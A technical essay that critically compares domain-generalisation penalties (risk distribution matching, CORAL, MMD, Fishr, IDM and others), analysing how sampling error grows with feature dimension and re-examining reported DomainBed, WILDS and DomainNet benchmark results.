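A penalty that compares fewer numbers requires fewer estimates from each batch. Risk distribution matching, which Nguyen and colleagues propose as an alternative to methods such as CORAL and CausIRL, compares the fewest. It ignores the features and compares domains only by the loss, which is a single number per example. Other methods keep the features but compare them one at a time, compare only their variances, or project them onto a few directions first. These methods can avoid much of the sampling error that CORAL has with 2,048 features, but they miss some differences that CORAL can detect.

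### Matching losses

A domain's risk distribution is the distribution of the model's loss over its examples. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues recommend, a training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch from each of the m domains and compute the loss of every example.
2. Find the domain with the highest mean loss.
3. Pool the losses of all m domains.
4. Compute MMD² between that worst domain's losses and the pooled losses, using a Gaussian kernel.
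5. Multiply the result by λ, add it to the average loss, and adjust the network's weights to reduce the total.

The other version compares each domain's losses with the pool and averages the m results. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the MMD² of the worst domain, the one with the highest mean loss, is an upper bound on this average, so reducing that MMD² should bring all the domains closer together. The bound holds if the worst domain is also the farthest from the pool, because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

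The farthest domain may instead be an unusually easy one. Suppose photographs and paintings have the same risk distribution, and let D be the MMD² between that distribution and the risk distribution of cartoons. Photographs and paintings make up two-thirds of the pool, so the squared distance from the pool is D/9 for each of them and 4D/9 for cartoons, an average of 2D/9. If cartoons have the highest mean loss, the penalty is 4D/9 and the bound holds. If they have the lowest, the penalty is D/9, half the average it is supposed to bound.

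In a training run on PACS with sketches as the unseen domain, Nguyen and colleagues found that the worst domain's MMD² stayed slightly above the average. The assumption therefore seems reasonable there, but it isn't a general rule. With two training domains, the assumption doesn't matter, because both domains are equally far from the pool and the two versions are identical.

Driving the worst-domain penalty to zero guarantees that all domains have the same mean loss, though their risk distributions may still differ in other ways. At zero penalty, the worst domain has the same risk distribution as the pool, and therefore the same mean loss. The pool's mean loss is the average of the domains' mean losses, and the highest mean can equal the average only if all the means are equal.

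### Why it works on Colored MNIST

Matching the losses across training domains can rule out colour on Colored MNIST, where matching features fails. The table compares two models, one that uses only colour and one that uses only shape. Each assigns its answer a probability equal to its accuracy across both training domains, which is 85% for colour and 75% for shape.

| Model | Error rates in the two training domains | Loss when right | Loss when wrong | Mean losses in the two domains |
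|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 10% and 20% | 0.16 | 1.90 | 0.34 and 0.51 |
| Shape only | 25% and 25% | 0.29 | 1.39 | 0.56 and 0.56 |

The shape model has the same risk distribution in both domains, so its penalty is zero. The colour model's penalty is positive, but its average loss is 0.14 lower, so λ must be large enough for the penalty to outweigh that advantage. Nguyen and colleagues got their best results with λ between 1,000 and 10,000. Such high values make sense because a network can rely on colour slightly rather than entirely. The reduction in average loss is roughly proportional to this reliance, but the penalty is proportional to its square, so a small λ would leave some reliance on colour.

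The success does not show that low dimension is the cause. Suppose the penalty instead compared the model's predicted probability of label 1, which is also a single number per example. Half the digits are red in every domain, so the colour model would output 0.85 for half the images and 0.15 for the other half in both training domains. The penalty would be zero, and training would favour colour. The colour model's losses differ between domains only because they also depend on the labels.

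Nguyen and colleagues attribute their advantage over V-REx, which penalises only differences in mean loss, to matching entire risk distributions. But on Colored MNIST they matched only the mean and variance, and V-REx came within about a percentage point of their accuracy. For the two models in the table, matching the mean is enough, because each model has only two possible losses and its error rate therefore determines the whole distribution.

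They also suggest that their method generalises better because it prioritises the worst domain. That can't explain this case, because switching from colour to shape raises the mean loss in both training domains. A method that only minimised the worst domain's loss would therefore prefer the colour model.

### What the loss leaves out

Dong and colleagues give a theoretical argument for matching losses. If every loss lies between 0 and M, the chance that the risk on the test domains differs from the average over all domains by at least ε is at most

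M² · I(loss; domain) / (2ε²)

A loss depends only on an example's features and label, so it cannot contain more information about the domain than those two do together. The bound is therefore tighter than the one for features and labels. But a loss can contain more information about the domain than the features alone, as it does in the colour model. Dong and colleagues suggest matching losses to avoid high-dimensional matching. As with their bound for features, matching losses across the training domains is only a substitute for what the bound requires.

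Two domains can have identical risk distributions and very different features. This is an advantage if the differences don't affect predictions, but it also means the penalty can't detect a spurious feature that is equally reliable in every training domain. If colour predicted the label correctly 85% of the time in both training domains of Colored MNIST, the penalty for a model that used only colour would be zero.

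Matching losses across domains can also penalise a good model. Suppose two hospitals have equally clear slides, but 5% of the labels are wrong in one and 15% in the other. The best classifier would have a different distribution of losses in each hospital. A heavy penalty on that difference would favour a classifier whose losses were more alike, even if it made more mistakes.

Another problem is that when a network fits its training data almost perfectly, all the losses are close to zero, and so is the penalty, regardless of how the network performs on new examples. Nguyen and colleagues observed something like this on OfficeHome, which has about 240 images per class. When they turned the penalty on after 1,500 steps of ERM, it was already very small on the training images but larger and erratic on validation images from the same domains.

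Like class-by-class matching, matching even one number per example can require large batches. If two domains have error rates of 10% and 20%, the estimated difference between them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points with 32 images per domain, 5 points with 88 (the default on PACS) and 0.3 points with 25,000, the batch size that Nguyen and colleagues used on Colored MNIST.

### Sorting one feature at a time

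Per-sample distribution matching, proposed by Dong and colleagues, keeps all the features but matches each one separately. For each feature, it sorts the b values from each domain, averages the values at each rank across domains, and penalises each value's squared distance from the average for its rank.

For example, take one feature and four examples per domain, with values 3, 0, 2, 1 in S and 5, 1, 2, 4 in T:

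| Position | S | T | Average | Squared distance of each from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The penalty is the average of the last column, which is 0.625. Reducing it moves the values in S up and the values in T down, and the upper two pairs move fastest because they are farthest apart.

Pairing values in sorted order gives the smallest total squared distance. For example, if one domain has the values 0 and 1 and the other has 1 and 2, pairing them in order gives a total of 2, while pairing 0 with 2 and 1 with 1 gives 4. Dong and colleagues prove that undoing such a crossing never increases the total. For a single feature, the average distance between sorted values is the Wasserstein distance between the two batches.

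Unlike CORAL, sorting can distinguish the standard normal distribution from a uniform distribution with the same mean and variance. With unlimited data, the average squared distance between their sorted values is 0.046. But two batches of 32 examples from the same normal distribution differ by about 0.15 on average by the same measure. Each domain would need about 120 examples for this difference from sampling to fall below 0.046.

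The offset for each feature does not depend on how many other features there are. If a feature is normally distributed with the same mean in both domains and standard deviations s and t, the expected average squared distance is

s² + t² − 2κst

Here κ is just below 1 and depends only on the batch size b. For b = 32, it is about 0.92. Reducing this quantity raises the smaller standard deviation whenever it is less than κ times the larger one. If the variances are 2 and 1, the smaller standard deviation is 71% of the larger, so the penalty raises the smaller variance and lowers the larger one. With 2,048 independent features and the same batch size, CORAL's usual penalty lowers both variances.

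The cost of this advantage is that the method ignores every relation between features. Take four examples with two features each:

- S: (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4)
- T: (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1)

Both features have the sorted values 1, 2, 3 and 4 in both domains, so the penalty is zero. But the correlation between the features is +1 in S and −1 in T. A classifier that predicts "giraffe" when the features sum to more than 5 would predict it for half the examples in S and none in T.

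### Matching gradients as well

Dong and colleagues' full algorithm, inter-domain distribution matching (IDM), applies the sorting method to the features and to the final classifier's gradients. Like losses, these gradients depend on the labels, in their case through the prediction errors. For each class, the error is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the label is that class.

By default, IDM gives the gradient penalty a weight of 1,000 and the feature penalty a weight of 1. Dong and colleagues argue that the gradient weight should increase with concept shift and the feature weight with covariate shift. They turned feature matching off for the original Colored MNIST because that dataset has little covariate shift. IDM's good performance on it therefore came from matching gradients, which have more entries than the features do.

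### Matching only variances

A simpler way to match features one at a time is to keep only the diagonal of CORAL's covariance matrix. With 2,048 features, this reduces the number of distinct entries from 2,098,176 to 2,048. For two identical domains with independent features of variance 1, the sampling offset becomes

4d / (b − 1)

With b = 32, the offset is 264 instead of 270,700. If a tenth of the variances double in one domain, the true gap is still 205, because only the diagonal differs. Li and Chen's estimate removes the offset for the full matrix, which leaves random noise of 256. Removing it for the diagonal alone would leave only about 8. Dropping the covariances therefore makes this difference much easier to detect.

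Matching variances along each axis can miss a change in correlation completely, depending on the choice of axes. In the earlier example with correlations of +0.9 and −0.9, the variances along the original axes are all 1, so matching them does nothing. Along the two diagonals, the variances are 1.9 and 0.1 in one domain and 0.1 and 1.9 in the other, so matching them would detect the entire difference.

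Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, apply the idea to gradients. For each domain, they compute the variance of every entry of the gradient over the examples, which gives a vector v_e. With v as the average of these vectors, the penalty is

(1/m) Σ ‖v_e − v‖²

Methods that match gradients across domains often use only the gradients of the final classifier. With a ResNet-50 on PACS, each of these gradients has 14,336 entries, so Fishr compares 14,336 variances. The full covariance matrix would have about 103 million distinct entries.

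According to Dong and colleagues, matching the full covariance matrix of the gradients worked no better in the Fishr paper than matching only its diagonal. They take this as confirmation that matching a high-dimensional distribution is ineffective. Sampling noise could have hidden any benefit from the off-diagonal entries, but those entries may also add little useful information beyond the variances. If noise is the reason, matching the full matrix should start to work better than matching the diagonal as batches grow. The result also concerns gradients, so it doesn't show that CORAL would do equally well by matching only the variances of the features.

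Ramé and colleagues also prove that part of the Fishr penalty compares prediction errors directly. A classifier usually adds a constant, called a bias, to each class score. The gradient for a bias is the prediction error, so matching this part of the gradient across domains matches the mean squared error. On Colored MNIST, the colour model has mean squared errors of 0.0925 and 0.1625 in the two training domains, while the shape model has an error of 0.1875 in both. Fishr can therefore rule out colour for the same reason as risk distribution matching, even though it compares many more numbers.

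### Random directions

Sliced Wasserstein distance applies the sorting method to random directions in feature space, not just to the original features. Computing it involves projecting every example's features onto a random direction, sorting the resulting numbers in each domain, comparing the sorted lists, and averaging the result over many directions. Each comparison involves only one dimension, but a direction can combine several features, so the method can detect changes in the correlation between them.

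In the four-example case above, adding each example's two features gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 in S, and 5, 5, 5 and 5 in T, so the sorted lists now differ. With unlimited data, comparing two distributions in every possible direction is enough to determine whether they are the same.

Matching along random directions works much less well in high dimensions, because each direction mixes all 2,048 features and gives each feature little weight. If a tenth of the variances double in one domain, the variance along almost every random direction rises only from 1 to about 1.1. The sorting penalty then needs larger batches to raise the smaller variance. The table assumes independent, normally distributed features and compares the usual forms of the penalties, without a correction for the sampling offset.

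| Penalty on 2,048 features | Examples per domain needed to raise the smaller variance |
|---|---|
| CORAL with the full covariance matrix | more than 2,050 |
| CORAL with variances only | 4 |
| Sorting each feature | 7 |
| Sorting along random directions | about 56 |

Comparing domains along random directions is a poor way to detect differences in correlations among many features. In the earlier example, 1,024 independent pairs of features have correlations of +0.9 in one domain and −0.9 in the other. Along a random direction, positive and negative contributions from different pairs largely cancel. With unlimited data, the average squared distance between the sorted values is about 0.0008, compared with a sampling offset of 0.15 for batches of 32. Li and Chen's estimate of the full covariance gap detects the same difference easily.

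Random projections also tend to hide differences in the shape of individual features' distributions, because a weighted sum of many independent features is close to normal even if the features are not. If every feature were normal in one domain and uniform in the other, with the same mean and variance, the random projections would have nearly identical distributions in both domains. Sorting the values of each original feature and comparing them across domains would detect the difference, given large enough batches.

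### Learned subspaces

Choosing the directions deliberately may be better. Domain-invariant component analysis learns its projection from the training data. On PACS, another natural choice is to match the seven class scores, which depend on only seven directions in the feature space. Deep CORAL similarly matched the 31 class scores on Office.

If CORAL's usual penalty were applied to seven independent scores with equal variances, it would need only 10 examples per domain to raise the smaller variance in the same kind of case. But it would not penalise any differences in the other 2,041 directions, which the classifier could start to use later in training. Matching scores also does not use labels, so it would not rule out the colour model on Colored MNIST.

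Finding directions along which domains differ requires much more data than measuring the difference along a fixed direction. Suppose two domains have identical distributions, with 2,048 independent features of variance 1, and each has 2,000 training images. By a standard result on random matrices, the variance in one domain's training set will appear to be about 4 along some direction. The variance along that direction in the other domain's training set would be about 1, so a method that selects directions where the domains differ would choose it. If the features varied along only 50 directions, with variance 1 along each, the largest apparent variance would be about 1.3. Learned subspaces are therefore much more reliable when the effective dimension is low, as it often seems to be.

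A method from industrial inspection shows how to use a subspace with very few examples, though at the cost of a strong assumption. Han, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, start with a trained detector of defects in manufactured parts. They correct its features for a new batch of products, whose lighting or position may have changed, using two to eight images that are known to be free of defects:

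1. Divide each image into a grid and compute a feature vector for each cell.
2. For each cell, subtract the average of the k feature vectors from each of them.
3. Find the directions spanned by these differences, of which there are at most k − 1.
4. In every later image, remove the part of the feature vector's deviation from the average that lies in those directions.

With eight images, the method removes at most seven directions per cell, so it doesn't need enough data to rank directions or choose how many to remove. But it assumes all variation among the defect-free images is irrelevant. Han and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation cannot separate the effects of a new environment from ordinary variation between normal parts. The method also leaves in place any constant offset from the original training data.

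SPARC raised the average AUROC of seven detectors by 13.8 percentage points on two collections with deliberate changes in conditions. (AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random defective image a higher anomaly score than a random normal one.) Its effects were small and mixed on two collections without such changes. This is good evidence that removing a few directions can help. However, SPARC uses images from the new environment, which domain generalisation doesn't allow, and it removes variation within one domain instead of matching several domains.

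### Matching gradients and Hessians

Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, go in the opposite direction and match more numbers. Their method, closed-form moment alignment, compares two properties of the loss in each domain, both with respect to the final classifier's weights. One is the average gradient, g_e. The other is the Hessian, H_e, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The penalty for each domain is

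α ‖g_e − g‖² + β ‖H_e − H‖²

where g and H are averages over the domains, and α and β are weights.

The reason for matching both is that they determine how the loss behaves near the current classifier. If the weights change by a small amount u, the loss in domain e becomes approximately

L_e + g_e·u + ½ uᵀH_e u

If the losses, gradients and Hessians agree across domains, any nearby classifier has almost the same loss in all of them. Chen, Si and colleagues use this to bound the loss in an unseen domain, assuming that the domain is a mixture of the training domains. They defend the assumption by noting that mixtures of enough normal distributions can approximate any smooth distribution. But that result depends on being free to choose the normal distributions, and the training domains are fixed.

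For one example with features x and predicted class probabilities p, the Hessian is

(diag(p) − ppᵀ) ⊗ xxᵀ

The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of the first matrix multiplies a full copy of the second. The label does not appear in this formula, so only the gradient term depends on it. In the colour model on Colored MNIST, p(1 − p) is 0.1275 for every image, and half the images are red in each domain, so the Hessians are identical. The average gradients still differ because the model is slightly underconfident in one domain and overconfident in the other.

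The same example helps explain why Fishr works. Ramé and colleagues motivate it partly by noting that the variance of the gradients approximates the diagonal of the Hessian. For the colour model's bias, the Hessian entry is 0.1275 in both domains, but the gradient variances are 0.0925 and 0.1625, which only average to 0.1275. If the approximation held perfectly within each domain, the two variances would be equal, and the part of Fishr's penalty that covers the bias could not distinguish colour from an invariant feature.

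Closed-form moment alignment still has the dimension problem. With d features and C classes, the Hessian has (dC)² entries, or about 206 million for a ResNet-50 on PACS. Each example's Hessian has rank at most C − 1, so a batch of 32 covers at most 192 of the 14,336 dimensions. If the predicted probabilities were the same for every example, the squared gap between two domains' Hessians would be proportional to the squared gap between the domains' average products of pairs of features. The sampling offset would then be about as large relative to the true gap as it is for CORAL.

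Chen, Si and colleagues do address the memory problem. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, their direct calculation needed more than 75 GB, but a version that avoids storing the full matrix needed less than 14 GB. It relies on the way the Hessian factors into two smaller matrices. If A₁ and A₂ are the matrices diag(p) − ppᵀ for two examples, the inner product of their Hessians is

tr(A₁A₂) · (x₁·x₂)²

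The same formula could remove the sampling offset without reducing the number of dimensions, although random noise would remain. The squared size of a domain's Hessian is the average of this inner product over independent pairs of examples, so one could leave out each example's pairing with itself, as Li and Chen do for covariances.

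## What the experiments say about dimension as the cause

A large number of features makes some penalties hard to estimate, but the calculations don't show how much this lowers accuracy. If dimension were the main reason that matching gives disappointing results, methods that compare one number per image should clearly beat otherwise similar methods that compare thousands. The methods in published comparisons usually differ in other ways too, and most of the differences in accuracy are small.

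### How DomainBed compares methods

Most of the evidence comes from DomainBed, which covers seven datasets:

| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | three strengths of the link between colour and label | 70,000 | 2 |
| Rotated MNIST | digits rotated by 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° or 75° | 70,000 | 10 |
| VLCS | four collections of photographs | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
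| OfficeHome | art, clip art, product images, photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hold out each domain in turn and average the results. For each method and held-out domain, they try 20 random combinations of settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and λ. They run the whole study three times with new random choices and report the mean and its standard error. They trained 58,000 models for the published version.

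Somebody then has to choose among the 20 models, and DomainBed offers three rules for this:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the best accuracy on images held back from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** omits each training domain in turn, measures accuracy on the omitted one, and retrains the best settings on all the training domains.
- **Test-domain validation** picks the model with the best accuracy on images held back from the test domain. A real user could not do this, so it only indicates what a method might achieve with better selection.

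The rule for selecting a model can matter more than the training method. V-REx, which penalises differences in mean loss, averages 51.8% on Colored MNIST with training-domain validation and 67.0% with test-domain validation. Under training-domain validation, all 14 methods score about 10% when the domain with reversed colours is held out, because the models that do best on the training domains rely on colour. High scores on that domain therefore depend on using test labels to select the model, as well as on the penalty. On PACS, training-domain validation ranks CORAL first, ERM second and MMD third. Leave-one-domain-out validation reverses this order, with MMD at 83.2%, ERM at 83.0% and CORAL at 82.6%.

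Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point on average. Their results support this under two of the model-selection rules, but under leave-one-domain-out validation CORAL scores 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, a gap of 1.8 points. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

### Scores on five datasets

Nguyen and colleagues tested risk distribution matching on the five non-digit datasets. The table lists their results beside those of DomainBed and of Chevalley and colleagues. All three used a ResNet-50 and training-domain validation.

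| Method | Numbers compared per image | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| CORAL | 2,048 | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.6 |
| MMD | 2,048 | 77.5 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 42.2 | 23.4 | 58.8 |
| CausIRL with CORAL | 2,048 | 77.5 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 47.3 | 41.9 | 64.2 |
| CausIRL with MMD | 2,048 | 77.6 | 84.0 | 65.7 | 46.3 | 40.3 | 62.8 |
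| Risk matching, every domain | 1 | 77.8 | 86.6 | 67.0 | 47.1 | 43.1 | 64.3 |
| Risk matching, worst domain | 1 | 78.4 | 87.2 | 67.3 | 47.5 | 43.4 | 64.8 |

Nguyen and colleagues report an average of 63.3 for MMD, which is its average over all seven DomainBed datasets. The five scores in their table average 58.8. Using that figure widens risk matching's lead over MMD from 1.5 points to 6.0, but DomainNet alone accounts for 4.0 of the 6.0 points.

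The lead over CORAL is only 0.2 points. CORAL did better on three of the five datasets, and its average has a standard error of about 0.25 points if the errors on the five datasets are independent. The version of risk matching that compares every domain with the pool scored slightly lower than CORAL. Both versions of risk matching match a single number, so the choice of which domains to compare made more difference than matching one number instead of 2,048.

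The set-ups also differed in ways that probably helped risk matching. Nguyen and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from earlier papers. They trained their own method with 70 to 100 images per domain on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome, whereas DomainBed's search covers 8 to 45. They also began with a stage of plain ERM and then lowered the learning rate, while CORAL and MMD have no such stage in DomainBed. Finally, they report how batch size and λ affect accuracy on unseen domains. If they used those results to set their search ranges, information about the test domains influenced the ranges, even though the final selection did not use it.

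Repeating the benchmark changes the scores by more than 0.2 points. In the first version of their study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported 63.8% for ERM and 64.1% for CORAL on the same five datasets. In the published version, ERM scored half a point lower and CORAL half a point higher, so CORAL's lead grew from 0.3 to 1.3 points.

In a more controlled comparison, Nguyen and colleagues raised λ from 0.1 to 5 in their own runs on PACS, and average accuracy increased by 1.6 points. This is decent evidence that the penalty on losses helps, but not that it helps because a loss is one-dimensional. It could also help because a loss depends on the label, unlike the features that CORAL compares.

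It is also unclear why CORAL does as well as it does. With 2,048 features and small batches, its usual penalty mostly shrinks the features instead of aligning the domains, and mild shrinkage might itself improve generalisation. Assigning the training images to domains at random would test this, because the true gap between domains would be zero but the sampling offset would remain. Any gain over ERM in this test could not have come from matching real domains.

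### MMD on DomainNet

MMD's 23.4% on DomainNet is by far the worst score in the table, but it does not clearly show that high dimension is the cause, because at least one of the three repeats failed badly. The score's standard error is 9.5 points, compared with 0.1 for ERM, and with that mean and standard error, the lowest of the three repeats must be below 14%.

Poor model selection does not explain the failure, because MMD scored only 23.5 ± 9.4 even when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models on the test domain. In the failed repeat, even the best of 20 random settings must have done badly on several held-out domains, so one unlucky value of λ could not have caused the failure.

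In the first version of the study, MMD scored 39.4 ± 0.8 on DomainNet, less than two points below ERM. It also had the highest average of all nine methods over the seven datasets under two of the three selection rules. The later version used the same kind of network, with the same 2,048 features, and lists the same search ranges for λ and batch size. The number of features therefore can't explain MMD's later collapse, and the actual cause is unknown.

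CausIRL provides a second comparison at the same width. Under leave-one-domain-out validation, CausIRL with MMD scored 38.9 ± 0.8 on DomainNet, while pairwise MMD scored 23.4 ± 9.5. Chevalley and colleagues suggest that comparing two mixtures may be easier to optimise with many domains, and may balance invariance and accuracy better.

Mixing affects sample size and penalty strength as well as ease of optimisation. With five training domains and 32 images from each, each of the two pools contains 80 images on average, so CausIRL compares larger samples than pairwise MMD does. Its penalty is also weaker, equivalent on average to pairwise MMD with λ divided by roughly eight. The weaker penalty is an incomplete explanation, because both methods draw λ from 0.1 to 10 on a logarithmic scale, so about half of the draws for pairwise MMD give a penalty within the range CausIRL used.

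The 15.5-point difference is uncertain, because it is only about 1.6 times MMD's standard error. On the other six datasets, CausIRL's average was 1.3 points above pairwise MMD's under the same rule, and slightly below it under test-domain validation. On DomainNet, CausIRL avoided the collapse but scored below ERM's 40.6%. So matching 2,048 features doesn't have to cause a collapse on DomainNet, but matching them with MMD did not help either.

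Methods that compare very little also scored poorly on this dataset. V-REx compares one mean loss per domain and scored 33.6 ± 2.9 with training-domain validation. GroupDRO, which gives more weight to domains with higher losses and matches no distributions, scored 33.3 ± 0.2. Both scored about seven points below ERM.

### Tissue slides and cell images

Chevalley and colleagues also tested matching on two datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts. In Camelyon17, the task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the domains are hospitals. In RxRx1, the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments a cell received, and the domains are batches of laboratory experiments.

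| Method | Camelyon17 | RxRx1 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 29.9 ± 0.4 |
| MMD | 64.6 ± 10.5 | 28.2 ± 0.2 |
| CausIRL with MMD | 63.4 ± 11.2 | 28.9 ± 0.1 |
| CausIRL with CORAL | 62.7 ± 9.4 | 29.0 ± 0.2 |
| CORAL | 59.5 ± 7.7 | 28.4 ± 0.3 |

ERM beat every matching method on both Camelyon17 and RxRx1. The margins on Camelyon17 are large but comparable to the uncertainty in the scores. The margins on RxRx1 are only about one to two points but much clearer. Chevalley and colleagues conclude that comparing mixtures is better than comparing pairs of domains. Their results support this on RxRx1 and for CORAL on Camelyon17, but MMD did slightly worse on Camelyon17 when it compared mixtures.

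Sampling error could have contributed to these losses. For CausIRL on Camelyon17, Chevalley and colleagues used batches of 60 images from three hospitals, or about 20 per hospital. RxRx1 has more than a thousand classes, so two small samples from different experiments would contain mostly different treatments. Their features would therefore differ at any feature width, even if the experiments had been identical.

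The losses could equally occur because matching removes useful information, an effect Galstyan and colleagues observed on Camelyon17. The WILDS comparison does not vary the number of features or the batch size while keeping the method fixed, so it cannot separate these explanations.

### Larger batches help low-dimensional methods too

Larger batches should help if small ones are part of the problem, and on Colored MNIST they seem to help a great deal. The table gives accuracy on the domain with reversed colours, with models selected on the test domain. The small-batch scores for ERM, CORAL and MMD come from the first version of DomainBed. The V-REx figure is inferred from its average of 67.0% over three domains, assuming it scored about 73% on each of the other two, as most methods do.

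| Method | What it compares across domains | Batches of 8 to 512 | Batches of 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | nothing | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| V-REx | mean loss | about 55 | 71.6 |
| Fishr | variances of gradients | 58.9 | 71.2 |
| MMD | distributions of features | 50.2 | 66.4 |
| CORAL | means and covariances of features | 29.4 | 65.6 |

The two columns come from different set-ups. DomainBed uses a small convolutional network with 128 features, while the large-batch experiments that Nguyen and colleagues report use a simpler network with 390 units in each hidden layer. A batch of 25,000 contains all the training images from a domain, so every step uses the whole training set. Apart from Fishr's, the large-batch scores come from networks first trained with ERM. ERM scores slightly lower in the second column, so the second set-up did not simply make the task easier.

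V-REx appears to gain about 17 points although it compares only one average per domain. Small batches can therefore hurt a method's performance even when it doesn't match anything high-dimensional. CORAL gains more, about 36 points, as one would expect if dimension made the problem worse. But CORAL started much lower, and no method can do much better than 75% by using shape, so the sizes of the gains aren't directly comparable.

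CORAL's improvement is also hard to explain by better estimates alone. Even with perfect estimates, a heavy matching penalty should favour colour over shape and give an accuracy of 10%, not 65.6%. Selecting λ on the test domain may explain part of the gap, because it can pick a value at which training happened to end with a network that relied more on shape.

The initial weights mattered at least as much as the choice of penalty. From random weights, risk matching scored 56.3%, CORAL 55.3%, V-REx 55.2% and MMD 54.6%, and these differences are within the experimental error. Starting from an ERM-trained network raised each score by 10 to 16 points. Risk matching clearly outperformed CORAL and MMD only with this start, when it reached 72.4%.

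Nguyen and colleagues present this lead as a sign that matching losses is better than matching high-dimensional features. But each domain has 25,000 images for 390 features, or about 64 images per feature, so sparse data cannot be the main reason for the gap. The gap more likely arises because losses depend on labels, which would also explain why V-REx did almost as well.

A comparison using IDM, Dong and colleagues' method, changes less of the set-up. IDM scored 68.3% on the reversed domain with its moving average over recent batches and 48.7% without it. Here IDM matches only gradients, one entry at a time, yet using more data per comparison still seems to have raised the score by almost 20 points.

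Risk matching also improves with larger batches. Nguyen and colleagues varied the batch size on PACS and found that accuracy on unseen domains rose with batch size and was best at 70 to 100 images per domain. They report the same trend on VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, and say that limited computing power kept them from trying larger batches. They attribute the improvement to more accurate matching of the risk distributions, which are one-dimensional.

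Some of that improvement may come from extra training rather than from matching. They fixed the number of training steps at 5,000, so the network sees more images when the batch is larger. On DomainNet, batches with 30 images from each of five domains give about 1.9 passes through the training data, and batches with 60 from each give about 3.8. Running ERM at the same batch sizes would show how much of the gain comes from the extra training, but their batch-size experiments cover only risk matching.

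### Changing only the number of features

None of the comparisons above changes the number of features while keeping everything else fixed. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ResNet-18 (512 features) with ResNet-50 (2,048 features), but only for ERM. Average accuracy on the five datasets without digits was 58.0% with ResNet-18 and 63.3% with ResNet-50. (Their published averages, 62.8% and 66.6%, include the two digit datasets, for which the network did not change.) ResNet-50 is also deeper and was better to begin with, so the gain does not show that extra features are useful. The experiment also does not show whether CORAL's lead over ERM grows or shrinks with the number of features.

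Chevalley and colleagues come closer in their fairness experiments, which used two features for the Adult dataset and 32 for a smaller dataset of German credit records. With 32 features, a classifier predicted credit risk with 80.3% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for always guessing the most common answer. Another classifier predicted gender with 67.0% accuracy, slightly below the 69.0% for always guessing the most common gender, so MMD hid gender even at the larger width. But the datasets and networks differ, and the paper gives no scores at other widths, so these results are little evidence of how performance depends on d.

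A fairly simple direct test would be to insert a linear layer with 32, 128, 512 or 2,048 outputs between a ResNet-50 and its final classifier. At each width, one could train ERM, CORAL with its usual penalty, and CORAL with Li and Chen's estimate, tuning λ separately each time and keeping the batch size fixed. If the sampling offset is what hurts CORAL, its lead over ERM should shrink as the layer gets wider, and Li and Chen's estimate should restore much of that lead. If matching fails because it preserves spurious features or discards useful ones, their estimate should make little difference at any width.

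One would also need to measure the effective dimension at each width. A layer with 2,048 outputs may vary in only about 50 directions. Changing the width would then change the number of features but not the effective dimension, which determines the sampling offset.

### Larger pretrained networks

The ResNet-50 scores are now mostly of historical interest as a guide to the accuracy one can reach. HyperAI's *Domain Generalization On Domainnet*, a leaderboard, lists much higher results for methods built on CLIP, the model trained on images paired with text:

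| Method | Pretrained network | DomainNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PromptStyler | CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 65.5 |
| VDPG | CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 65.2 |
| VL2V-SD | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 62.8 |
| MoA | OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | 62.7 |
| CAR-FT | CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 62.5 |

These scores are about 20 points above the 41% to 43% that ERM, CORAL and risk matching reach with a ResNet-50. On DomainNet, risk matching beats ERM by only 2.5 points, and CORAL beats it by 0.6. This fits what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected, that the performance of networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on new domains depends mainly on their accuracy on ImageNet.

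PromptStyler, which scores highest of the five, does not train on images from the source domains. It uses text prompts to imitate different visual styles, so it has no image features from different training domains to match. Some of its advantage may come from CLIP's training data, which was collected from the web and probably included many sketches, paintings and pieces of clip art. If so, the held-out domain is more familiar to CLIP than to a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs.

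The networks in this table also produce fewer features than a ResNet-50. CLIP's image vector has 512 numbers in the ViT-B/16 version and 768 in the ViT-L/14 version. If those features were independent with equal variances, CORAL's usual penalty would need just over 512 or 768 images per domain to bring unequal variances together, compared with about 2,050 for a ResNet-50. Even 512 is far more than a typical batch. The leaderboard scores come from different methods on different networks, so we can't tell from them whether a matching penalty would improve CLIP's accuracy. Testing that would require comparing the penalty with ERM on the same pretrained network, with the same batches and selection rule.
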